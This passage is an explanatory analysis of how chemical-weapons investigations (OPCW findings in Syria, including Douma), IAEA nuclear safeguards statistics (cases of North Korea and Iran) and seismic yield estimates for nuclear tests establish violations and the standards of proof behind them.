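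The inspectors also collect blank samples of the same kind of soil from nearby places that the agent did not reach. For blood and urine, the blanks come from local people who were not exposed. If a chemical turns up in both the blank and the crater sample, it may come from a farm pesticide or a dirty glove rather than a bomb.

The samples then travel cold and in the dark, usually on a commercial flight. According to the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, samples that inspectors carry are inviolable, subject to the treaty's provisions. The inspectors must preserve the chain of custody, the unbroken record of who held each sample and when.

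In the usual inspection procedure, the team then divides the sample into eight parts, according to the OPCW's overview. The inspected state receives one part, which it can test itself. The team uses two on the spot and keeps five in case outside laboratories need them. For alleged attacks, the OPCW also prepares spiked blanks, which are clean material with a known chemical added. It labels everything so that the outside laboratories cannot tell which container is which. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, an exercise report, describes the arrival of three unmarked containers holding the real sample, a control and a blank.

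These controls reveal errors in the same batch as the real samples. Reporting sarin in clean soil is a false positive, and missing it in a spiked blank is a false negative.

At least two outside laboratories must analyse the sample. The 1997 rules allow up to three, working at the same time, and require further analysis if their results differ. The laboratories report only to the Director-General, and they do not learn which container held what until the member states have studied the results. If there is enough material, the OPCW keeps a reserve sample until then.

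Splitting a sample between laboratories guards against a laboratory's mistakes, but not against anything that happened before the split. If an inspector's boots carried sarin into the crater, every laboratory will correctly find sarin. Carefully taken blank samples may expose this contamination, but no control can show whether someone poured the agent into the crater before the inspectors came.

### Two techniques and no false positives

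The main laboratory tool is gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture into its components and records the masses of each one's fragments. Analysts compare these masses with reference data on known chemicals. One match is not enough to identify a chemical. The OPCW's *Revised Standard Operating Procedure for Evaluation of the Results* (1998), a marking guide that the organisation has since replaced, required consistent results from at least two different techniques for every chemical. A mass spectrum and an infrared spectrum met this requirement, but results from two kinds of mass spectrometer did not, presumably because both could be wrong in the same way.

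The guide also required that the time a suspected chemical took to pass through the gas chromatograph be within 20 seconds of an authentic sample's time, and that the chemical's signal be more than five times as strong as the background noise.

The OPCW tests laboratories by sending them samples whose contents it knows. Its 58th test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, contained seven hidden chemicals, including thiodiglycol, which mustard gas leaves behind when it breaks down. The OPCW (2026) gave an A for identifying all seven, a B for six, a C for four or five and a D for three or fewer. Of 25 regular participants, 12 earned an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D.

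A chemical counted only if the laboratory supplied enough data to support its identification. Hungary's military laboratory reported all seven chemicals correctly but received a D because it did not supply enough data for any of them. Seven of the eight laboratories that received a B also named all seven, but supplied too little data for one.

A laboratory that reports a chemical that was not in the sample gets an F in the OPCW's proficiency test, however many chemicals it identified correctly (OPCW, 2025). Participants in the 51st test reported seven false positives in total (OPCW, 2022), and one of the 24 regular participants in a 2025 test on biomedical samples got an F (OPCW, 2025).

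Only designated laboratories may analyse real samples. To earn or keep that status, a laboratory must hold accreditation for this kind of analysis and score three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three tests. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including Russia, China, Iran and the United States. Four of the 29 were temporarily suspended and could not receive samples.

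These rules make it very unlikely that two laboratories will both be wrong. If each had a one in 24 chance of reporting a false positive (an illustrative figure from a single test), and their errors were independent, both would do so in about one in 576 cases, and they would name the same wrong chemical even less often. When two designated laboratories agree, the remaining doubt is mostly about where the sample came from.

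### Tracing sarin to a stockpile

Sarin can carry traces of the process used to make it. Syria's method mixed isopropanol, a common alcohol, with the precursor methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF). The reaction also produces a corrosive acid, and Syria added hexamine to absorb it. Hexamine alone is weak evidence, because people also use it in explosives and camping fuel.

Impurities in the DF were stronger evidence. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks, and the OPCW kept samples of its DF. After a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) compared these samples with sarin from the town. The UN Security Council had created the JIM in 2015 to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The JIM reported three types of marker chemicals in the sarin, among them hexafluorophosphate,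 which pointed to DF made with hydrogen fluoride. That gas is dangerous to handle, which suggested that the DF was made in a chemical plant rather than an improvised workshop. The JIM called the markers a strong indicator that the sarin came from Syria's stockpile. Investigators later found a similar profile in sarin from Ltamenah, a town bombed in March 2017.

A chemical match of this kind identifies the source of the precursor but not who used the sarin. If rebels had captured some Syrian DF, sarin they made from it would carry the same markers. OPCW inspectors never managed to reconcile Syria's declaration of its stocks, so nobody could rule out theft from the inventory alone. Investigators needed evidence about aircraft and munitions to rule it out.

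The weight of a match also depends on how rare the markers are elsewhere. OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), the report of an expert group that met for two years, identifies this as generally difficult to estimate because chemical attacks are rare, reference collections are small, and governments are reluctant to share sensitive data. The group also examined how storage and weather may alter a sample's profile. Its report introduces the statistical evaluation of forensic evidence, which usually relies on the likelihood ratio. This compares how probable a match is if two samples share a source with how probable it is if they do not.

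Suppose the markers appear in nearly all sarin made from Syrian DF, and chemists have made 30 batches by other routes without finding them. The markers could still occur in as many as 10% of such batches, since 30 in a row would then lack them about 4% of the time. Finding the markers in a sample therefore multiplies the odds of a Syrian source by at least about ten, which raises a 50% probability to 91%. If 300 batches had lacked the markers, the factor would be about 100 and the probability would rise to 99%. Both results assume that the test batches resemble what a rebel chemist would have made, which is hard to check.

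Using a likelihood ratio also allows a sensible division of work, in which the laboratory states how strongly the chemistry favours one source and investigators combine that with everything else they know. The expert group similarly calls chemical forensics "just one element within a broader, multi-source investigative framework".

The group made 19 recommendations, including better training, a shared database and practice exercises. One addresses a gap in the proficiency tests, which measure whether a laboratory can identify a chemical but not whether it can match two samples to the same source. An A on the current tests is therefore weak evidence of a laboratory's skill at the kind of comparison that linked the sarin to Syria. The OPCW once added an optional trace sample to its tests, but few laboratories took part. The group wants it to try again with a defined scenario and specific forensic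 questions.

### How the Investigation and Identification Team decides

The JIM's mandate ran out in November 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted by 82 to 24 to have the organisation itself identify attackers in Syria, and its Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) started work a year later. The team may examine only incidents where the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used.

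According to the team's first report (OPCW, April 2020), the JIM had already attributed six of the 39 eligible incidents. The team picked nine of the remaining 33, partly for the severity of the attacks and the reliability of the available information, and began with three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. Choosing cases with good evidence lowers the risk of a false accusation, but many attacks with weaker evidence may never be attributed.

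Before weighing the evidence, the team wrote down the ways in which the attacks could have happened:

- someone prepared the weapons elsewhere, brought them to the site and used them there;
- an aircraft dropped them;
- someone launched or spread them by other means;
- there was no chemical attack, and someone planted chemicals afterwards to blame the other side.

The team then tested these scenarios against six kinds of information: military activity and weather, the munitions, aircraft movements, victims' symptoms, the origin of the wreckage, and the chemistry. It interviewed 20 people and received help from 16 governments. It could not visit the site because Syria refused to recognise the team.

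The method works because an innocent explanation has to fit all the evidence at once. Someone faking the attack of 25 March, for instance, would have needed a chlorine cylinder that had broken through a hospital roof, at least 30 people with matching symptoms and a helicopter in the air at the right time. This safeguard is weaker when several pieces of evidence depend on the same local groups, so the team looked for corroboration from separate sources.

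The team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian air force jets had dropped sarin bombs on 24 March, affecting at least 16 people, and on 30 March, affecting at least 60, and that a helicopter had dropped the cylinder on the hospital. It thought the orders must have come from the highest levels of the armed forces but could not establish the specific chain of command "to the requisite degree of certainty".

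The team defined its standard of proof as reliable information, consistent with other information, that would allow "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that someone was involved. It explained this standard in two ways that do not quite agree. In a footnote, it compared the standard to reasonable suspicion, which need not mean a probability above 50%. But in the main text it added that an objective observer "would reasonably conclude that a violation was committed", which sounds like more than suspicion.

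The team described its evidence in stronger terms than either explanation of the standard, writing that its conclusions were "the only ones that could reasonably be reached". That is close to the test the ICJ applies to genocidal intent. The team was therefore probably surer about Ltamenah than the formal standard indicates, but a government reading the report cannot tell how much surer. The ICJ would treat such a finding with some caution and look at the evidence behind it.

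The IIT differs from the ICJ in how it treats evidence that the accused state keeps out of reach. In Corfu Channel the Court let Britain rely more freely on inference because Albania had exclusive control of its own territory. The IIT drew no conclusion from Syria's refusal to cooperate, although a Security Council resolution obliged Syria to give full access. The refusal was weak evidence of guilt anyway, because Syria rejected the team's legal authority and would probably have refused whether or not it was guilty.

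### Comparing the words

The investigators in Syria used several vocabularies for their certainty.

| Body | Question | Words for its certainty |
|---|---|---|
| UN mission, 2013 | Did anyone use chemical weapons? | "clear and convincing evidence" |
| OPCW Fact-Finding Mission, on Ltamenah | Did anyone use chemical weapons? | "very likely"; "more than likely" |
| JIM, 2015–2017 | Who used them? | "overwhelming", "substantial" or "sufficient" evidence |
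| IIT, since 2019 | Who used them? | "reasonable grounds to believe" |

The UN mission found "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets carrying sarin were used in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, in an attack that killed hundreds of people. Its team reached the area within days and took its own samples, but its mandate excluded the question of responsibility. It did publish the compass bearings of some rockets, and outsiders argued for years about what these showed about the launch sites.

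The JIM's three grades of evidence suited a council that has to choose between responses. The lowest, "sufficient", meant evidence credible and reliable enough for a finding, and the highest, "overwhelming", meant highly convincing evidence. The IIT has a single threshold, so it reports a barely adequate case and a nearly certain one in the same words.

Because the work is split between two teams, the combined finding can be less certain than either team's own. If the Fact-Finding Mission is 90% sure that someone used sarin, and the IIT is 90% sure which state was responsible, assuming someone did, then the probability that the named state carried out a sarin attack is 81%, unless the IIT's evidence also strengthens the first finding. At Ltamenah it probably did, since the wreckage and chemistry were relevant to both questions.

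### Objections from Syria and Russia

Syria and Russia argued that the Convention never gave the OPCW power to name culprits, and that member states could not create it by a vote. The IIT replied that the Convention lets the member states' conference decide any matter within its scope. The Convention also requires investigators of alleged use to report information that might identify the origin of the weapons. This reading is reasonable, though finding a weapon's origin is not the same as finding who used it. The IIT also stressed that it only establishes facts, and that governments decide whether a state has broken the Convention.

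The two governments' complaint about custody is stronger, because investigators could not collect samples themselves at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun and relied partly on local groups opposed to the Syrian government. Testing by two laboratories does not resolve doubts about where a sample came from. The IIT answered that it had examined the custody of each sample before and after the OPCW received it, and that it had based no conclusion on samples alone.

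Anyone forging the sarin evidence would also have needed DF, a sarin precursor, with the same impurities as Syria's stockpile. The Syrian government itself handed over samples from Khan Shaykhun, and OPCW laboratories found sarin in those too.

Syria and Russia also claimed that rebels and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue service, had staged attacks. The IIT received names of suspected stagers but found nothing to connect them to Ltamenah. Staging is harder to rule out by chemistry when the chemical is chlorine, because chlorine is widely used in industry, disperses quickly, and has no known signature linking it to a Syrian stockpile. The fiercest dispute was over a chlorine attack.

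### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018, as the Syrian army closed in on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, dozens of people died in an apartment building there. A yellow gas cylinder lay on its roof, and another lay on a bed in a flat elsewhere in the town. The Fact-Finding Mission first reached the site two weeks later, by which time Syrian and Russian forces controlled the town.

The OPCW's laboratories found no nerve agent, but they did find chlorinated compounds, including some that form when chlorine reacts with wood. Several of these can have other causes, such as hydrogen chloride or bleach, so the mission considered them together with witness accounts, medical information and engineering studies. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, likely chlorine gas, as a weapon.

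Two OPCW inspectors disputed the findings. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had examined the cylinders, wrote an assessment that leaked in May 2019. He concluded that there was a "higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed" than that they fell from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the mission, objected that managers had removed important caveats from a draft report. He argued that the chlorinated compounds occurred only at very low levels, and that the victims' rapid collapse and heavy foaming did not fit chlorine. Syria and Russia took up these arguments. Russia had already brought 17 people to The Hague to say that no chemical attack took place.

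The OPCW's first reply addressed Henderson's and Whelan's conduct and roles as much as their reasoning. An inquiry concluded in February 2020 that both had breached confidentiality. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, said that Henderson had not belonged to the mission and had worked without all its information, and that Whelan had left before it did most of its analysis. Henderson's lack of information bears on the quality of his assessment, but an inquiry into a leak cannot settle whether a cylinder fell from the air. The mission's better answer was that it had commissioned separate studies from experts in three countries, who agreed that the damage was consistent with falling cylinders.

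The IIT addressed the technical arguments in its January 2023 report. Over nearly two years it obtained 66 witness statements and considered data on 70 samples. It modelled how the cylinders struck the roofs and how gas would have spread through the building, and it consulted toxicologists. It found that the cylinder on the roof had ruptured and quickly released chlorine in very high concentrations, which could account for the sudden deaths. It investigated the staging theories and found no concrete information to support them.

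The team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that the gas killed 43 people the team had identified by name.

The case against staging is strong, because forgers would have needed to arrange the damage to two buildings, the gas and 43 deaths during a bombardment. But the dissenters exposed a failure of procedure. When a fact-finding body publishes only a consensus, outsiders cannot see which doubts it considered or why it rejected them, so those doubts look like revelations when they leak. WTO reports and ICJ judgments include dissenting opinions. The OPCW could have published Henderson's calculation next to the three studies that contradicted it.

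### What governments did

Three governments did not wait for any of these findings.

| Attack | Air strikes | Official finding of use | Official finding of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | 7 April 2017 | June 2017 | October 2017 (JIM) |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | 14 April 2018 | March 2019 | January 2023 (IIT) |

In 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, the airbase it believed the attack had come from. In 2018 the United States, Britain and France struck three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. Britain's published legal position on intervention required "convincing evidence, generally accepted by the international community as a whole", of extreme humanitarian distress, but set no standard for proving who had caused it.

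The OPCW's investigators later agreed with the three governments about who was responsible. However, the American assessment of Douma had cited information that pointed to sarin as well as chlorine, and the OPCW's laboratories found no trace of sarin. The error probably changed little, because the targets were chosen for their place in the weapons programme as a whole. It would have mattered more if the response had depended on which agent Syria had used.

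Governments that waited for findings got little from the Security Council. In 2016 the JIM held Syrian forces responsible for three chlorine attacks, but in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions. Russia blocked the JIM's renewal that autumn, soon after its finding on Khan Shaykhun. An ally of the accused could thus veto action on a finding, however strong the proof.

No state had a veto in the OPCW, and it went further. After the Ltamenah report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and any remaining weapons. Syria did not comply. In April 2021, nine days after a second IIT report blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack on the town of Saraqib, the member states voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the organisation. They had never done this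 to a member before. The penalty was mild, since Syria remained bound by the treaty and lost only its say in running it, but it suited a finding made at the lowest standard of proof. In February 2024 the IIT also made a finding against an opponent of the Syrian government, attributing a 2015 mustard gas attack to the Islamic State group.

The Assad government fell in December 2024, and its successors promised to cooperate. Arias visited Damascus in February 2025, and OPCW teams then began to visit sites that the old government had never declared. The organisation estimated that there might be more than 100 such sites. In October 2025 the Executive Council approved a faster procedure for destroying any remaining weapons.

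Medics from Douma also told Agence France-Presse that the old government had pressured them into denying the attack. Their account weakens some of the testimony Syria and Russia had relied on, though witnesses who changed their story under one government may have reasons to change it under another. Flight logs, storage records and orders would be better evidence, if they survive. They could also settle who gave the orders at Ltamenah, a question the IIT left open.

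## How nuclear safeguards fix error rates before inspecting

The IAEA's inspectors mostly make regular visits to plants where nobody suspects a violation, whereas the OPCW's investigators started work in Syria after a reported attack. The IAEA can therefore decide in advance how large a loss of material it wants to detect, how soon, and how many false alarms it will accept. Neither the ICJ nor a WTO panel commits to such figures.

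The inspections check compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each must also conclude a safeguards agreement, under which it declares its nuclear material and lets the IAEA check the declaration.

### How much, how soon and how surely

The IAEA measures losses in significant quantities, each roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. Its safeguards glossary lists these quantities, along with estimates of how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn each material into bomb parts.

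| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Pure compounds of highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The quantities allow for losses in manufacturing. Critics still think the plutonium figure too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg.

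The conversion times determine how often inspectors need to visit. The agency traditionally aimed to detect a loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, a loss of the same material in spent fuel within three months, and a loss of low-enriched uranium within a year. It now plans inspections and sets targets for each state, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity in a given period.

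Detection probabilities determine how much the inspectors check. The common levels are 20%, 50% and 90%. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so that a state must empty at least four to obtain 8 kg. The agency's formula is:

cans to check = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

Here *N* is the number of cans, *β* is the probability of missing the loss that the agency is willing to accept, and *D* is the number of cans the state would have to empty. For a 90% chance of finding at least one empty can, inspectors check 44 at random. For a 50% chance they check 16, and for a 20% chance they check 6. The formula assumes that they always recognise an empty can when they open it.

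The agency also chooses the false-alarm probability before it runs a test. It generally picks a small value, such as 1%, and says it does so because inspectors have to follow up every alarm. Choosing the value in advance also avoids the suspicion a WTO panel faces when it names its threshold late.

### The material-balance test

Inspectors can count fuel rods and sealed cans. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium, so it handles the material as liquid and powder, and inspectors have to rely on accounts. At the end of each period the operator takes stock and calculates:

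material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 260 kg, ships out 255 kg and finds 52 kg at the end. Then 3 kg is unaccounted for. Some discrepancy is expected, because each of the four figures is a measurement with its own error. The agency combines these errors into a standard error for the whole balance, written σ. If nobody has taken any plutonium, the results should scatter around zero with that standard error.

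For a 5% false-alarm probability, the agency would raise an alarm when the missing amount exceeds 1.645σ, because a normally distributed error is larger than that only 5% of the time. If someone has removed 8 kg, the results scatter around 8 kg instead. To raise the alarm in 95% of such cases, the 8 kg must lie another 1.645σ above the alarm line:

8 kg ≥ 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ, so σ ≤ 8 ÷ 3.29, or about 2.4 kg

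With a standard error of 2.4 kg, the alarm line is at about 4 kg, so the 3 kg in the example would not raise an alarm. A 1% false-alarm probability raises the line to 2.33 standard errors, and the standard error then has to be 2.0 kg or less.

### Why the test fails at large plants

The IAEA expects the standard error of a plutonium reprocessing plant's material balance to be about 1% of the material. That is good precision for a plant that handles radioactive acid, but at a large plant 1% is a lot of plutonium. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, published by the Japanese campaign group CNIC, compares the small plant at Tokai with the much larger one at Rokkasho. The table applies the 1% figure to both, with one balance a year and a 5% false-alarm probability.

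| Plant and plutonium separated in a year | Standard error | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg | Loss detectable with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai in 2004, 259 kg | 2.6 kg | 93% | 8.5 kg |
| Rokkasho's planned tests, 3.5 tonnes | 35 kg | 8% | 115 kg |
| Rokkasho at its design capacity, about 8 tonnes | 80 kg | 6% | 263 kg |

At Tokai's rate the test nearly meets the goal. At Rokkasho's full capacity the agency would raise an alarm 5% of the time when nothing was missing and 6% of the time when a bomb's worth of plutonium was, so an alarm would hardly change anyone's estimate of whether Japan had diverted any. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued more generally that technical and political obstacles kept the IAEA from meeting its detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can nuclear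 fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion*.

Closing the balance more often helps against a sudden theft. The large plant handles about 160 kg in a week, so a 1% standard error is 1.6 kg, which is inside the limit. But fifty weekly tests at a 5% false-alarm probability would produce two or three false alarms a year, and would be nearly useless against a state that took 160 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly standard error. Adding up the weekly results helps only a little. If the errors were independent from week to week, the standard error of the yearly total would be 1.6 × √50, or about 11 kg, and the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg would be about 17%. In practice the chance would be lower, because a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every week.

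The IAEA therefore also has inspectors seal containers, install cameras, take their own samples, test the operator's instruments and compare the building with its declared design. At plants with large amounts of plutonium, inspectors may be present continuously. When critics raise the problem, the Japanese government points to seals and surveillance, while CNIC replies that the material balance remains the core of the system. The government is right that cameras make it hard to remove plutonium unnoticed. But nobody can calculate the chance that a state has found a route the cameras miss, so the detection probability chosen in advance does not describe the whole system.

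In January 2003, government scientists announced that the Tokai plant should have extracted 206 kg more plutonium than the 6.9 tonnes it had recovered since 1977. In April the government cut the gap to 59 kg and blamed a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The remaining 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, but it is only 0.9% of the total, which is about what one would expect if the plant's measurements had been slightly off in the same direction for years.

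The IAEA attributed the discrepancy to poor measurement of liquid waste. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, said it "remains confident in its conclusion" that no material had gone missing. The material balance alone could not justify that confidence, since errors of this size could hide the loss of several bombs' worth of material. Most of the confidence must have come from the agency's inspections and its own measurements.

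### From an alarm to a vote

When the figures do not match, inspectors first look for an innocent cause, such as a copying mistake or a faulty scale. If a significant inventory difference remains, the agency classifies it as a possible anomaly and asks the state for an explanation. The agency also sends the state a formal report on each inspection, usually within 60 days, which includes any discrepancy still open. If the state's answers are inadequate, the agency can ask for a special inspection, which may cover places that routine inspectors have no right to enter.

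The Director General can then take the matter to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can call on the inspected state to act, find it in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council.

The false-alarm probability applies only to the first step, not to the Board's vote. Accepting a few false alarms is reasonable at that step because the immediate consequence is a question to the operator. By the time the Board votes, the evidence includes the state's answers, satellite images and intelligence from other governments, and nobody has fixed an error rate for this evidence or a standard of proof for the governors.

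### A proven violation and a missing assurance

Under paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors can report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. It does not have to find that the state diverted any. Even a finding of diversion does not require proof of a bomb programme, because the agency's definition includes removing declared material "for purposes unknown".

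| Finding | What the evidence has to establish | Who loses if doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| The state diverted material | The material left peaceful use | The accusers |
| The state broke a duty to declare material or admit inspectors | The omission or the refusal | The accusers, though the agency's own records may settle the point |
| The agency cannot rule out diversion | The agency lacks information it needs | The inspected state |

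An inspection agency can be certain that it lacks assurance of a state's compliance even when a violation is unlikely. Suppose governments think there is a 5% chance that a state has hidden plutonium, and the state then bars inspectors for unrelated reasons. The agency can truthfully report that it cannot rule out diversion, but the chance of diversion is still about 5%.

Resolving doubt against the inspected state is reasonable because it agreed to inspections and can usually end the doubt by allowing them. The ICJ does not go this far, since the accusing state must still convince the court even when the accused state withholds evidence. The IAEA's approach is harder to defend when the state has a good reason for refusing inspections, or when other governments treat the lack of an IAEA assurance as proof of guilt.

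### North Korea's 90 grams

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly 1% of a significant quantity, in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant at Yongbyon and sent the dust to laboratories.

The laboratories could date the plutonium because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.35 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the build-up restarts from zero. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is 2^(*t*/14.35) − 1, which is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. The dust contained plutonium of several ages, which suggested separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the plant's waste did not match the declared plutonium either.

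This was strong evidence that the declaration was wrong, but it did not show how much the plant had processed, because a smear of dust looks much the same for grams as for kilograms. Partly on the basis of American satellite images, the agency suspected that two undeclared sites held reprocessing waste, and it wanted to examine them. North Korea said they were military sites and refused. Director General Hans Blix formally requested a special inspection in February 1993, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

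On 1 April 1993 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. It reported to the Security Council that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. In May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

The finding was cautiously worded given how much evidence there was. The samples showed that North Korea had misreported its past plutonium production, and it refused access to the places that could have shown by how much. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, does not show how much it had misreported, because by then it had separated more plutonium.

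### Iran before and after the bombing

In Iran the IAEA also began with particles, which were of processed uranium and came from places Iran had never declared. From 2019 it asked Iran for explanations and judged most of the answers not technically credible. In May 2025 Director General Rafael Grossi reported that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme, using undeclared material, until the early 2000s. He added that the agency had no credible indications that such a programme was continuing. A separate report put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at a little over 400 kg.

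On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. It cited Iran's repeated failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material, according to the text of a later IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

Israel had been preparing the attack for months, so the sequence of events does not show that the vote caused it. Israel justified the attack by citing an imminent threat of an Iranian bomb, but the Board had not found such a threat. Within days, Grossi said publicly that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

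The bombing also changed what the agency was unsure about. Before it, the dispute was about decades-old activities, and inspectors visited Iran's declared plants almost daily. Afterwards the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared them void in November. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026.

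By November 2026, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors could not verify the location or condition of Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. At 60% enrichment, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency's traditional goal was to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but it had not checked this stock for 17 months. Grossi's report of 13 November stated that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

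The same report singled out an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned their first visit for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

Al-Ahed News' *Iran Slams IAEA Board's Flawed Resolutions* reports that Iran's mission in Vienna called the Board's resolutions "ultra vires" (beyond its powers), one of several objections Iran has made to the findings. The argument is weak because the safeguards agreement expressly lets the Board act when the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion.

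Iran's stronger argument is that it cannot safely let inspectors in. Its ambassador called access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* reports that the three countries told the Board in a joint statement that normal inspections could fully resume only after the attacks and threats ended. Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, according to The Business Times, which notes that military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months.

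The IAEA's glossary counts any inability to reach a safeguards objective as a possible anomaly, "regardless of the reason". The agency can therefore accurately report that it lacks assurance even if American and Israeli bombing is part of the cause. But the reason matters to anyone who infers guilt from Iran's refusal. As in the cod dispute, a refusal is evidence of cheating only if honest states refuse less often than cheating ones. A state with nothing to hide might well keep the location of its uranium secret if it expected the information to reach the people bombing it. Iran's refusal is therefore weak evidence that it has diverted anything. The risk of bombing does not, however, excuse withholding the quantity and chemical form of the stock, which Iran could report without saying where it is.

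The Board found Iran in non-compliance again in June 2026, this time for refusing access and information. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. A similar report in 2006 led to a series of sanctions resolutions, but the Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely now because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any resolution.

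Grossi told the Board on 18 November 2026 that Iran had still not provided information on its nuclear material and facilities or let inspectors into them, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The exception was the Bushehr power reactor, which inspectors had visited in September. He proposed that inspectors return in gradual, technical steps. Iran said that talks on restarting inspections could not resume while the United States was threatening further attacks.

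## How states judged seismic evidence of nuclear test violations

Each government has so far interpreted the evidence of underground nuclear explosions itself and announced its own verdict, whereas a board of governments votes on the findings of IAEA inspectors. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of testing weapons above an agreed size, and in 2026 it accused China of secretly testing a small one. Both times the main public evidence was seismic. Distant stations had recorded how strongly the ground shook, and the United States had to infer the explosion from those recordings.

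### One magnitude, two yields

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. It bans underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons (kt). One kiloton is about the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 13 kt. Neither state ratified the treaty before 1990, but both said they would respect the limit.

To estimate the yield of a Soviet test, American seismologists measured its P waves, the fast compression waves that pass through the Earth's interior. At each station they calculated a magnitude:

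magnitude = log(*A* ÷ *T*) + distance correction

Here *A* is the height of the largest early wave in nanometres and *T* is the length of one cycle in seconds. The logarithm is to base 10, so a wave ten times as high adds one unit. The seismologists averaged the results from many stations and converted the average into a yield with a formula based on explosions of known size. They knew the yields of American tests in Nevada and some French tests, but very few Soviet yields.

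Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, set two such formulas side by side, with the yield *Y* in kilotons:

- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log *Y*
- The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log *Y*

For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.0, the Nevada formula gives log *Y* = 2.08 ÷ 0.81, or a yield of about 370 kt, nearly two and a half times the limit. The Kazakhstan formula gives log *Y* = 1.55 ÷ 0.75, or about 117 kt, which is legal. For a test of exactly 150 kt at the Soviet site, the Nevada formula would give a yield of about 470 kt.

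The formulas for estimating yield from magnitude differ between the Nevada and Kazakhstan test sites because the rock beneath them differs. Unusually hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy of P waves, while the cold, solid rock under Kazakhstan transmits them well. Seismologists call the resulting difference in magnitude the bias, and they subtract a correction for it from Kazakhstan magnitudes before applying a formula based on Nevada tests. The US government also made this correction but kept its exact constants secret. The dispute of the 1980s was about the size of the correction. An error of 0.1 magnitude units changes the estimated yield by about a third.

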